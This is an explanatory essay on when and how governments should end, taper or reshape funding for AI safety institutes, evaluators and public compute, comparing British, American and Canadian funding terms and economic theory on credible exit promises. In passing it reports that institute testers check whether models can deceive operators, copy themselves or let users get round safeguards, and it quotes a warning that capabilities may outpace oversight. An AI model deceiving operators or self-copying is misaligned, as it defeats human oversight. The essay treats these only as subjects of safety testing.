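# When and how governments should end or reshape support for AI safety institutions

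## What does the state pay for in AI safety, and what would an exit be?

State support for AI safety is the public money, staff and equipment that governments use to study what advanced AI models can do and how they might cause harm. Much of it dates from November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Governments can also pay for evaluators, organisations outside both the developer and the government that test models or audit a developer's safety practices. They also pay for public compute programmes, which give computing capacity to researchers who could not otherwise afford it. Ministers explained in detail why they were starting this support, but have said much less about when they would end it. An exit condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that names the event, date or finding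 that should lead a government to end, reduce, move or redesign its support.

### What the money buys

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, was the first of its kind. It is a civil service directorate with more than 100 technical staff, and it tests models, does its own research and gives grants to outsiders. Its testers check whether a model would help somebody mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, how easily a determined user can get round the safeguards, and whether the model can deceive its operators or copy itself. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute has no power to block a release. When it was founded, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023)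 that the institute would not act as a regulator, declare a model safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

The department's first argument for paying was that some safety tests depend on state secrets. Judging whether a chatbot's advice would really help someone make a nerve agent takes a person who knows which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified, so a private laboratory can't run the test properly. The department also promised research that companies and universities could not or did not take up. Much of this research can't be sold. If a researcher shows that some type of safeguard fails, every developer benefits, so no single developer has much reason to pay for the work. Any exit depends on how long each argument holds. The need for classified knowledge will probably remain in ten years, but industry can fill a research gap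 within a year, which would remove that part of the case for public money.

If evaluators are worth supporting, it is because they don't work for the developer. The department observed that in 2023 only a few private organisations tested the most advanced models. Most of that testing took place inside the leading AI companies, and outsiders could not verify the results. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives an example of what an outsider can add. Enkrypt AI, a security firm, tested the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found it more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and content bearing on chemical and biological risks. Enkrypt AI did not need permission because DeepSeek had put R1 online for anyone to download. To test a closed model, an evaluator needs access from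 the company whose work it is checking, and preferably income from another source, which a government can provide.

Governments fund public compute programmes because computing is expensive. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports, from the first official evaluation, that the government put £250m into the first stage and that 43 universities have run 414 projects on the machines. The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to write it into law, worries that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies" (quoted in Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

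(Both programmes serve AI research in general, of which safety research is one part. Universities don't rely on them for everything, either. In a survey that Salmon cites, national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use, and the survey probably over-represented people who already used those facilities. The case for public compute is strongest for the very large job that no campus cluster can run.)

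### Forms of support, and who can stop each

The form of the support determines who can end it and how fast. An in-house directorate is staffed by civil servants and funded from its ministry's budget, so ministers can reshape it by announcement. In July 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), said in part of one sentence that the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing appointments to the institute's senior posts, as in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the prime minister's own unit for AI strategy.

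A core grant funds an organisation as a whole, usually for a fixed term, and lets its managers decide how to spend most of the money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American funder of basic research, is supporting three new Science and Technology Centers in roughly this way, with $90m over five years, or about $6m a year each if the split is even. The centres don't work on AI safety, but a government could fund an evaluator on the same pattern. The natural time for the funder to stop is when the grant comes up for renewal, and until then the centre can hire people and plan.

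Project grants are more exposed to cancellation, because each pays for one piece of research and the funder may be able to end it midway. From April 2025 the NSF terminated grants in bulk after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. The terminated grants included research on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Because the objection was to the subject matter, good results would not have protected them.

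The state can also buy a service. The British business ministry bought the evaluation of the AI Research Resource from London Economics, a consultancy, and it could buy tests of an AI model from an evaluator in the same way. The buyer can stop by not placing another order. This makes it the easiest form of support to end, but probably also the worst at keeping a skilled team together between orders.

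With shared machines, researchers get computing time instead of cash. This support shrinks without any decision, because hardware ages. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer ranking, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. A government can therefore exit by not buying the next machine. It can also stop paying the people who make the machines usable. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* describes a separate NSF award of $35m over five years for NAIRR's operations centre, which will run the portal, training and user support. If the NSF let that award run out, most newcomers would have trouble using the processors even if they stayed switched on.

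### Kinds of exit

When people talk about exit, they usually mean closure, in which the body stops work, its staff leave and nobody takes over the job. Closure this complete is the rarest kind of exit, because some other office generally inherits something.

A taper is a planned, stepwise reduction in state funding. A government might cover all of an evaluator's costs for three years, then 60 per cent, then 30, then nothing. This gives the evaluator time to find other customers, and the government several chances to notice if the evaluator is failing to find them.

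Graduation is the end of a support period, after which a centre is expected to live on other income. Something close to this happened to Bede, a supercomputer shared by eight universities in the north of England, when its funding ran out in July 2026. Six of the eight agreed to keep it running for another year, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). Manchester's share of the machine rose from an eighth to a sixth, and researchers outside the group lost their allocation. Bede survived but lost the part of its work that was most like a public programme, because the universities now paying had no particular reason to fund outsiders. An evaluator that graduates to living on fees from AI developers could likewise keep the tests those developers want and drop others.

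In a merger or transfer, the work continues elsewhere, as it has at the AI Security Institute. This can still be disruptive. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that, seven weeks after the announcement, ministers were still admitting that parts of the old technology department had no destination, though the institute had a named one from the first day.

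A change of mission keeps the institute open but alters what it does. This is the hardest exit to see from outside, because the budget can rise while a line of work ends. Britain's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" may have been a sign of one. Brookings welcomed it as a clearer focus on national security and crime. But the founding list of tests also covered bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. Anyone wanting to know whether the state has stopped that work would have to check the tests one by one, because the name and budget don't show it.

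Finally, a government can replace its own money with a levy, a compulsory charge on the companies whose products make the work necessary. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is already funded by fees from the financial firms it regulates. Companies can't withdraw a levy as they could a gift. The British government's new AI biosecurity laboratory will have £100m of public money and up to £200m in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those credits are a contribution from the companies and shouldn't be counted as a levy.

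### The legal and budget terms

Several of these exits depend on legal provisions such as sunset clauses, which end a body, programme or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. For example, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override American states' laws on AI development for only three years. Lawmakers can also change such a date, and the same draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to the end of fiscal 2035.

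A sunset review formally examines, before the sunset date, whether a body should continue and in what form. In Texas, a commission made up mostly of legislators reviews state agencies before the date when the law would otherwise abolish them.

In the United States, authorisation and appropriation are separate steps. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and usually caps its spending, while an appropriation is a law that provides the money. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20m a year, for fiscal 2027 to 2032, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American safety institute is now called. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10m for CAISI.

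An institute can receive an appropriation before it has a basis in statute, as CAISI did while the bill to provide one was still in committee. The ceiling also reflects little knowledge of what the work costs. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, called $20m "insufficient" and proposed $100m, then withdrew the proposal because, he said, nobody could yet know the right figure.

Congress funds agencies through annual appropriations bills, each covering many agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81bn for a group that includes the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and the NSF, which runs NAIRR. A dispute over any other part of the bill, such as prisons or space telescopes, can delay funding for CAISI and NAIRR.

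A programme's default is what happens to it if the decision-maker does nothing by the deadline. NAIRR began as a pilot due to expire in January 2026, so it would end unless the NSF acted to keep it. A directorate with no end date continues unless someone acts to close it. Depending on the default, a minister who does nothing can end a programme or keep it going without having formed a view of it.

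### Two ways to be wrong

A government deciding whether to stop supporting an AI safety institution can err by keeping one that is no longer needed or no longer independent, or by closing one that is still needed and independent. Any rule that makes one mistake rarer tends to make the other more common, so it helps to write down the trade-off.

Let *p* be the probability that the body is no longer useful, *K* the harm from keeping it by mistake and *C* the harm from closing it by mistake. The expected harm is *pK* if the government keeps the body and (1 − *p*)*C* if it closes it. Closure is therefore the better choice only when *p* is greater than *C*/(*K* + *C*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the government should close the body once it is more than 50 per cent sure that the body is no longer useful. If closing it by mistake is nine times worse, the government should wait until it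 is more than 90 per cent sure.

The calculation is simple, but *K* and *C* are hard to estimate. Part of *K* appears in a budget, but part does not, because a body that has lost its independence can still lead the public to believe that somebody is checking. *C* is even harder to estimate, since nobody sees the flaw that a closed institute would have found. Brookings cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found some evidence that the language models of the day gave an unskilled attacker no more help with a biological weapon than the internet did. A minister could have taken that as a reason to close a testing body, but Brookings argued that more capable models might change the answer and urged Congress to make the American institute permanent.

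That argument makes a good case that testing is needed, but a weaker one that the institute should do it. Brookings' best example of a useful warning, about DeepSeek, came from a private firm. Making the institute permanent would also protect it from being closed by mistake, but only by making it more likely to stay open when it should close.

Evidence from the people who benefit doesn't help much with *p*. In the evaluation of the AI Research Resource, the vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. They may be right, but people who get free supercomputer time will rarely say that the state should take it away, and it is hard to imagine a survey result that would have led a minister to stop funding the resource.

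The formula also combines "no longer needed" and "no longer independent" into one condition, although they call for different exits. If other organisations now do a safety institute's work well, closing it loses little. If the work still matters but the institute has become too close to the companies it tests, closing it removes a bad check without replacing it. It would be better to move the institute to a new parent ministry, change its source of income or appoint new managers, provided that someone has noticed the problem.

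## What exit terms do today's AI safety institutes have?

Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes without passing a law, and as of mid-November 2026 neither institute had its own statute. The British institute depends on ministers' decisions and a conditional funding promise made in 2023. The American institute is funded by annual appropriations, and Congress is considering bills that would give it a legal basis, two of which would also set an end date. It is hard to tell from these texts who is responsible for noticing when an institute is no longer useful or no longer independent.

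### One condition in the British founding paper

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the British institute in November 2023 by making an existing body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. It promised to keep paying the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". That clause is the nearest thing the institute has to an exit condition.

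"It" is the institute, so the institute has to make the case for its own budget. It must show a "requirement", meaning that the money is still needed, not that it has spent the money well. An institute whose tests were poor could pass because the country would still need good ones. An institute that had grown too close to the AI companies could pass for the same reason. If the institute couldn't make its case, the government would be free to pay less, but the clause covers only "that level" of funding and doesn't provide for closing or moving the institute.

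The department didn't say what evidence would count, who would judge it or when. The judge could be the department itself, the Treasury, Parliament or the external advisory board the institute inherited from the taskforce, and they might well disagree. The phrase "an annual amount" suggests an annual check but doesn't require one. The department also didn't give the 2024–25 figure. It mentioned only the government's initial £100m for the taskforce, with no split by year, so readers couldn't tell from the paper how much spending the institute was supposed to justify.

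The time horizons don't match either. The department called the new body "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem" and said it was prepared to invest significantly "over the coming decade", or until about 2033, but it committed the annual sum only to the end of the 2020s. It also promised priority time on the AI Research Resource, with no end date or conditions. In 2028, a minister could cite the funding clause to justify cutting the institute or the word "permanent" to justify keeping it.

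The department can reasonably defend not setting a precise test of continued need in 2023, because hardly anyone outside the companies had tested the most advanced models and such a test would probably have become outdated. But it could still have fixed a date for a review and named a reviewer without knowing what the review would find.

### More money and more tasks under the same condition

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could drop part of the founding programme without first finding that the work was no longer needed, because the 2023 condition covered only the size of the budget.

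The department that had written the funding condition disappeared in the July 2026 reorganisation. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) described the main changes, a merger with the trade department and the return of digital policy to the culture department. Four months after the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, its website still placed it in the old department, probably because nobody had updated the footer. It is unclear whether the Cabinet Office took on the funding condition along with the staff.

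Funding has grown anyway. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120m in a single sentence that gave no period and no condition. That would be a very large increase for a directorate of this size if it were spent in one year, but only £30m a year if it were spread over four. The same announcement specified "£10 million per year" for research on AI and jobs, so the Treasury could give an annual figure when it wanted to. A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, put the whole Budget package at another £500m, but that figure covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing, so it can't be used to work out the institute's share.

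The institute's tasks have grown too. Under plans the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, it will propose new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, offer to evaluate companies' models, and share its expertise with other countries. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. These may all be good ideas, but they make the 2023 condition easier to meet, because an institute with more tasks and more governments relying on it can nearly always show a continued requirement for its budget.

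The clearest statement of need so far came from the institute itself. On 29 November its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He read two passages from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and one of those MPs published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations"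 and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

This is good evidence that somebody should be testing these models, and there is other evidence too. Burnham told the same MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that some people in the AI laboratories had said intervention was needed. A government that applied the 2023 condition this winter would surely find that the institute met it. But the government gets much of its evidence about the need for testing from the institute, which would lose money if that need went away. Nothing suggests that the directors overstated their case, but a weaker institute could just as easily write a similar letter in a quieter year, and no outsider has the job of checking it.

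### The argument over a British statute

MPs have been pressing for legislation, though with other aims. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work and pointed out that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The MPs observed that this doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and of any power to halt their deployment.

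Ministers haven't ruled out legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A few days later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder.

The argument is almost entirely about what the state may demand from companies. The MPs' ten gaps don't include how long the institute should last or who should check that it still works. Yet a statute would change the exit terms, even if nobody intended it to. Ministers can now close the institute by announcement. If Parliament created it by law and gave it powers, ministers would normally need Parliament's agreement to abolish it, which would shift the default further towards keeping it open. That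 may well be right for a body that has to stand up to large companies, but it is also a reason to settle the review date in the same bill, because the government would have little cause to reopen the subject afterwards.

(It isn't obvious which MPs would carry out such a review. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee exists to examine the merged business and science department, and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office.)

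### What the American institute has now

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As in Britain, the new name dropped the word "safety," and the change did not require a vote by the legislature. A House bill would now rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

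The Center's one regular exit point is the annual appropriation, because Congress has to act again each year if it wants to earmark money for the Center. According to Roll Call, Congress provided up to $10m for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. That amount is a ceiling, so the Commerce Department may have some room to shrink the Center without asking Congress.

A yearly budget vote is in principle a stricter exit term than anything in Britain, but in practice it is a poor way to examine one small office. A $10m office would be about one dollar in 8,000 of the $81bn bill that the Senate's appropriators recommended for fiscal 2027, and legislators could keep or drop it for reasons unrelated to its work.

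### How the House bill would end the Center

Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, a bill to put the Center into law, on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee voted on it a week later. The replacement text prepared for that meeting, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), authorises $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. It then has a one-sentence sunset clause, under which the section creating the Center would terminate five years after enactment.

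The authorisation ends with fiscal 2032, on 30 September 2032, whereas the sunset falls five years after the bill becomes law. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the section would terminate on 1 January 2032, nine months before the spending authority expired. The two dates would coincide only if the bill became law at the end of September 2027. If it became law later, the Center would outlast its authorisation. The mismatch would do little damage, since Congress can appropriate money without an authorisation and has been doing so for CAISI. But it suggests that nobody planned the end date around the point when Congress would have to decide about money.

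It is also unclear what would end. The Center existed before the bill, so the Commerce Department could perhaps keep running it afterwards. But everything the section adds would lapse, including the power to hire up to 15 experts outside the usual civil service pay rules, the legal basis for voluntary testing agreements with developers, and the guarantee that information from companies stays confidential and can't be used to regulate them. The bill has no provision for agreements still running on the last day, or for confidential material already in the Center's files. A developer deciding in 2031 whether to hand over an unreleased model would have good reason to worry about this, so the Center could lose access to models well before the section lapses.

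The bill would provide for several reviews of the Center, but none of whether to continue it. The commerce secretary "may" study whether to move the Center elsewhere in the department or make it an agency in its own right, and what funding and powers it should have. The subjects listed for the study don't include closing the Center. The bill doesn't require the study or set a deadline for starting it, but a completed study must go to two congressional committees within 30 days.

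The secretary must also report to Congress every year, within 90 days of the president's budget. The report must give the Center's budget, describe "any goals, priorities, and metrics", compare American and foreign AI systems, and set out staffing gaps and worrying new capabilities. Because of the word "any", a department that had set no metrics could apparently comply by reporting none. Even if it had set some, it would not have to say whether the Center had met them. It also would not have to consider whether private evaluators could now do the same work, which is one of the main things a legislator deciding on renewal would want to know.

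By law the president should submit the budget by early February, so the report is due by about early May. On the same assumption of enactment on 1 January 2027, the last report before the sunset would reach Congress around May 2031, nearly eight months before the section terminated. That would leave enough time for hearings and perhaps a short renewal bill. But the drafters didn't ask for anything in the final report that differs from earlier ones, and the department that runs the Center would write it.

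Outsiders would struggle to fill the gap. Under the House Science Committee text, the Center's director may publish an evaluation but doesn't have to, and needs a company's consent to publish anything that company has shared. Much of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. But it could leave members of Congress voting on renewal with little more than the department's own description of the Center's work.

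The committee focused on funding. Besides his proposal for $100m a year, Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on expert hires, according to Roll Call. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported more funding but wanted to avoid anything that might hold the bill back. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Roll Call mentions no amendment to the sunset, so the committee probably left the five-year limit unchanged. The bill then seems to have stalled. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics's tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no step after the committee's approval on 25 June.

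### Two other American drafts

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, contains a better exit clause. Senator Todd Young introduced the bill in February with three co-sponsors from both parties. It would create the Center within NIST and set up a testbed programme, in which NIST, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories would work with companies to test AI systems. The testbed programme would end seven years after enactment. The agencies running it would have to evaluate it within three years of its start and send their findings to Congress.

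Assuming enactment on 1 January 2027 again, the programme would have to start by 1 January 2028, the evaluation would be due by 1 January 2031, and the programme would end on 1 January 2034. Congress would have at least three years to read the findings and fix, renew or drop the programme, far more time than any of the other texts leaves.

The evaluation is weaker than its timing. The agencies would grade their own work, using metrics they had written. They would have to measure whether the programme encouraged collaboration and helped government and industry adopt AI, but they wouldn't have to report whether the testbeds had found dangerous flaws or whether anybody had fixed them. A testbed that exposed a serious fault in a popular model might even score worse, because it could slow adoption.

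The U.S. Senate bill sets no end date for the Center itself and requires no evaluation of it. The director of NIST would report every year, but only on the contributions of a consortium of companies, academics and others that helps the Center. So the permanent body would get less scrutiny than the temporary programme. This may be partly because a sunset prompts drafters to consider what Congress will need to know when the date arrives. But a sunset alone isn't enough, since H.R. 9363 has one and requires no evaluation.

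Obernolte's other proposal came just before H.R. 9363. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of 2 June that he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100m a year for the Center for fiscal 2027 to 2029 only, and would end the Center's section three years after enactment. If it were enacted on 1 January 2027, the Center's funding authorisation would end on 30 September 2029, three months before its legal basis, the reverse of the order in H.R. 9363.

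The Center could keep operating in those months because unspent appropriations would stay available. It could also charge fees, up to the cost of its work, to the largest AI developers and to the private auditors it would license. Its director could spend those fees from a separate Treasury account without a further vote in Congress. This would partly protect the Center from a bad budget year, but it would also weaken the one exit point that exists today. The sunset would then matter much more, and like the current exit point, it comes without a review.

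Within three weeks, the same congressman proposed $100m a year with a three-year life in the draft and $20m a year with a five-year life in H.R. 9363. The draft's budget is larger partly because it lists 27 duties for the Center, while H.R. 9363 lists seven. The difference in lifespan is harder to explain by how long testing is expected to be needed. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, and the Center's three-year life may come from that bargain.

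| Text | Money for the institute | End date | Review of whether to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| British founding paper, 2023 | 2024–25 level each year to the end of the decade | None | None scheduled; the institute must show a "continued requirement" |
| H.R. 9363, committee text | $20m a year, fiscal 2027–32 | 5 years after enactment | None; annual report by the Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100m a year, fiscal 2027–29, plus fees | 3 years after enactment | None; annual report by the Center's director |
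| S. 3952, the Center | No sum in its section | None | None; annual report on the consortium |
| S. 3952, the testbeds | No sum in their section | 7 years after enactment | Agencies evaluate themselves within 3 years of the start |

### A fixed term in Canada

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a fixed budget of C$50m over five years. The institute will need new money to continue after that, so the government will have to make a decision around the end of the decade. The budget isn't a sunset clause, because no law abolishes the institute when the five years are up. The government could renew the money after a careful review, renew it without one, or let the institute shrink to whatever its parent ministry could spare.

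## Why is a promise to end support hard to believe?

Canada's five-year budget, and the three- and five-year limits in the American bills, would change how an institute behaves only if its managers expected the government to keep to them. Economists have studied promises to end support since the 1970s, first for loss-making state factories and later for young industries sheltered from imports. Many found that a government that sincerely means to stop will often have a good reason to continue when the deadline arrives, and that the recipients can foresee this.

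### The rescue that makes sense at the time

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, saw that firms in socialist economies never faced bankruptcy. They knew the state would cover their losses, so they paid little attention to profit. He called this the soft budget constraint, meaning the expectation that a funder will cover a shortfall whatever it said beforehand. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) notes that economists now apply the idea to market economies as well.

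Most early explanations were political. Governments dislike closing factories because it puts people out of work. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that budgets can be soft even without political pressure.

Suppose a government spends 10 on a new testing centre, which turns out to be poor. Finishing the centre's work would cost another 6 and produce something worth 8. The government would never have started if it had known it would pay 16 for something worth 8. But now that the 10 is spent, stopping means a loss of 10, while paying the 6 reduces the loss to 8, so the government pays. It is rightly ignoring the 10 and spending 6 to get 8, so this isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, which is carrying on because one has already spent so much. The centre's founders could do the same sum before they applied, which would give them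 reason to doubt a promise to end support.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, applicants know from the start whether their project is good (quick) or poor (slow), but the lender finds out only after putting in the first round of money. Applicants with a poor project gain personally if they finish it and lose if the lender stops them halfway, so a believable threat to stop would keep them from applying. The lender can't make that threat believable, because the two sides are always free to renegotiate.

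Suppose ten centres apply. Eight are good centres that each cost 10 and produce work worth 15, and two are poor ones like the centre above. The government gains 40 on the good centres and loses 16 on the poor ones, so its net gain is 24. If everybody believed that it would stop funding a poor centre after the first 10, the poor centres wouldn't apply and the government would gain 40.

Dewatripont and Maskin found that a threat to end funding becomes believable when money is spread among many small lenders. The first lender has no money left to rescue a poor project, so the project needs a second lender, which can't see how carefully the first supervised the work. To attract the second lender, the first must give up part of the eventual return. It therefore supervises less, and the finished project is worth less. If the value falls from 8 to 5, for example, nobody will lend the further 6 needed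 to finish it. Lenders end up better off because rescuing poor projects has become less profitable.

By contrast, a national government can usually find another £10m, and the ministry that supervised the centre also decides whether to rescue it. Caring about the public makes a promise to end support even harder to believe. A funder that counts everyone's welfare includes the benefit to the centre's own managers, so it will pay for some rescues that a profit-seeking bank would refuse. Suppose finishing the work would cost 6 and the result would be worth only 5. A minister who valued the benefit to the managers at 2 would count a total of 7 and could still justify the spending.

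The threat to stop a poor project halfway deters its managers only if being stopped would leave them worse off than never starting. That may not be true in AI safety, where two years spent running a government testing team would probably help somebody's career even if the team then closed. A firm end date could still save the government the cost of a rescue, but it might do little to discourage people with poor projects from applying.

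### Protection for young industries

Governments have long made similar promises to new industries. A young industry may be unable to compete with mature foreign rivals, yet its costs would fall as it gained experience. Because what one firm learns spreads to the others, no single firm has enough reason to pay for the learning. The government can support the industry instead, by subsidizing it or restricting imports.

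In 1848, John Stuart Mill accepted the argument for protecting an infant industry only if the industry could be expected, "after a time", to do without the protection. This is now called the Mill test. Charles Bastable later added that the total benefits must exceed the total costs of protection. An industry that costs 100 to protect and later survives without protection, but brings benefits worth only 60, passes the Mill test and fails the Bastable test. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, warns that both tests are clear in theory but hard to apply, because the costs and benefits keep changing as the industry learns and the government adjusts its support.

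Both tests help a government decide whether to begin support, but they don't give it a reason to stop on time. Most of the later economic work is about this problem. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce at the start but no longer the best to carry out when the time comes.

The problem is simplest when protection ends as soon as the firm improves. Say protection is worth 5 a year to a firm and a new machine would save it 3 a year. If buying the machine ends the protection, the firm is 2 a year worse off, even before paying for the machine. Miyagiwa and Ohno (1995), in *Closing the Technology Gap under Protection*, found that protection on these terms always delays the adoption of new technology. A permanent tariff speeds up adoption because the firm keeps both the tariff and the savings.

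The obvious remedy is a fixed end date that doesn't depend on what the firm does, but the firm has to believe that protection will end neither earlier nor later. *Credibility of Protection and Incentives to Innovate*, a later paper by the same economists (Miyagiwa and Ohno, 1999), models both doubts. If the firm suspects that the government will withdraw protection early once it innovates, it spends less on research than it would under free trade. If it expects an extension should it fail to innovate by the deadline, its research spending also falls below the free-trade level, and drops to zero as the deadline approaches, because innovating just before the deadline would forfeit the extension.

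*Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Matsuyama, 1990) models a government that threatens to open the market to make a protected firm invest. In one equilibrium, the threat works and protection lasts exactly as long as it should. But that equilibrium isn't "renegotiation-proof", because if the firm didn't invest, both it and the government would prefer a new deal to carrying out the threat. A firm that knows this has less reason to invest.

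Closer monitoring may not make the promise easier to believe. *Incentives, Protection, and Time Consistency* (Wright, 1995) assumes that everyone can see the firm's effort and costs, yet the promise to remove the tariff is still time-inconsistent, and the firm makes less effort than it would under a binding promise. Hiding the firm's costs from the government makes the firm try harder, but it also prevents the government from matching the tariff to those costs.

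A different difficulty arises when only the industry knows whether it is ready to do without support. *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection* (Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang, 2025) finds that the best policy in that case is to start with the highest subsidy and let it decline towards zero. The government should also reward the industry for admitting that it is ready, by paying it as much as it could have collected in subsidies by keeping quiet.

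Under this policy, the industry may never become competitive. If *c* is its starting cost and *c̄* is the highest starting cost at which protection is worthwhile, the chance that it ever does is (*c̄* − *c*)/*c̄*. An industry that starts at half the maximum cost therefore has only a 50 per cent chance, whereas it would be certain to become competitive eventually if the government could observe its progress and keep the subsidy constant. So the best policy can involve supporting an industry that never passes the Mill test. The policy also isn't time-consistent. The prospect of low subsidies in year eight gives the industry a reason to be honest in year three, but by year eight that incentive has already had its effect, and a new government would want to pay more than the old one had planned.

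If a government can't make a binding promise, the case for giving an industry more support can become a case for giving it less. *Time Consistency, Learning by Doing and Infant-Industry Protection* (Leahy and Neary, 1994) found that a government should give larger initial subsidies to industries that learn faster if it can commit itself to its future subsidies, and smaller ones if it can't.

*To Open or Not to Open* (Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero Luchtenberg, 2007) offers a more hopeful model, in which temporary protection leads firms to modernise and the arrangement survives renegotiation. It works if at least one firm is patient enough and, where the firms are far behind their foreign rivals, if the government is very patient too. The paper's main example is a failure, Mexico's textile industry, where for decades a collective agreement limited each weaver to six looms, although one weaver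 could have tended twenty automatic looms. Tariffs protected the mills while they fell behind, and few survived when the government cut those tariffs after 1985. Spain opened its economy gradually and did better, which the paper attributes partly to more patient firms and a more patient government. But it infers the patience from the result, so the comparison can't show that patience was the cause.

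### Which reasons for support run out

None of these models is about a public laboratory, but the refinancing model fits an in-house institute fairly well because much of the cost comes early, in recruiting specialists, building secure facilities and persuading companies to share their models. A minister who closed a disappointing institute would have to write off that investment, while another year's budget might look cheap. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, however, the lender always learns which projects are poor. A ministry that never commissions an independent review may not, and would then renew a poor institute without knowing that it was rescuing it.

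The work on young industries applies better to outside evaluators, since they might one day support themselves on fees. If an evaluator's yearly grant of £2m will end once it has £1.5m of paying work, signing the contract that reaches that threshold would leave it with less money, so its managers would have good reason not to sign. An institute could face a similar temptation if teaching private evaluators to run its tests weakened the case for its own budget. Staff who care about safety might share their methods anyway, but a funder shouldn't make them choose between doing that and protecting their budget.

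Before a government worries about whether its end date is believable, it should ask whether the reasons for its support will end. Some probably will. Skilled evaluators are scarce now, but training and experience can produce more. The market for independent tests is still small, but it could grow if insurers or large customers began to insist on them. These are infant-industry reasons, and Mill's test suits them.

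Other reasons for support will still apply in twenty years. Safety research will still be a public good that is hard to sell, some knowledge about weapons will still be secret, and evaluators will still need income from outside the companies they test. They may need it even more as the market grows, because an evaluator paid by many developers would lose more by annoying them.

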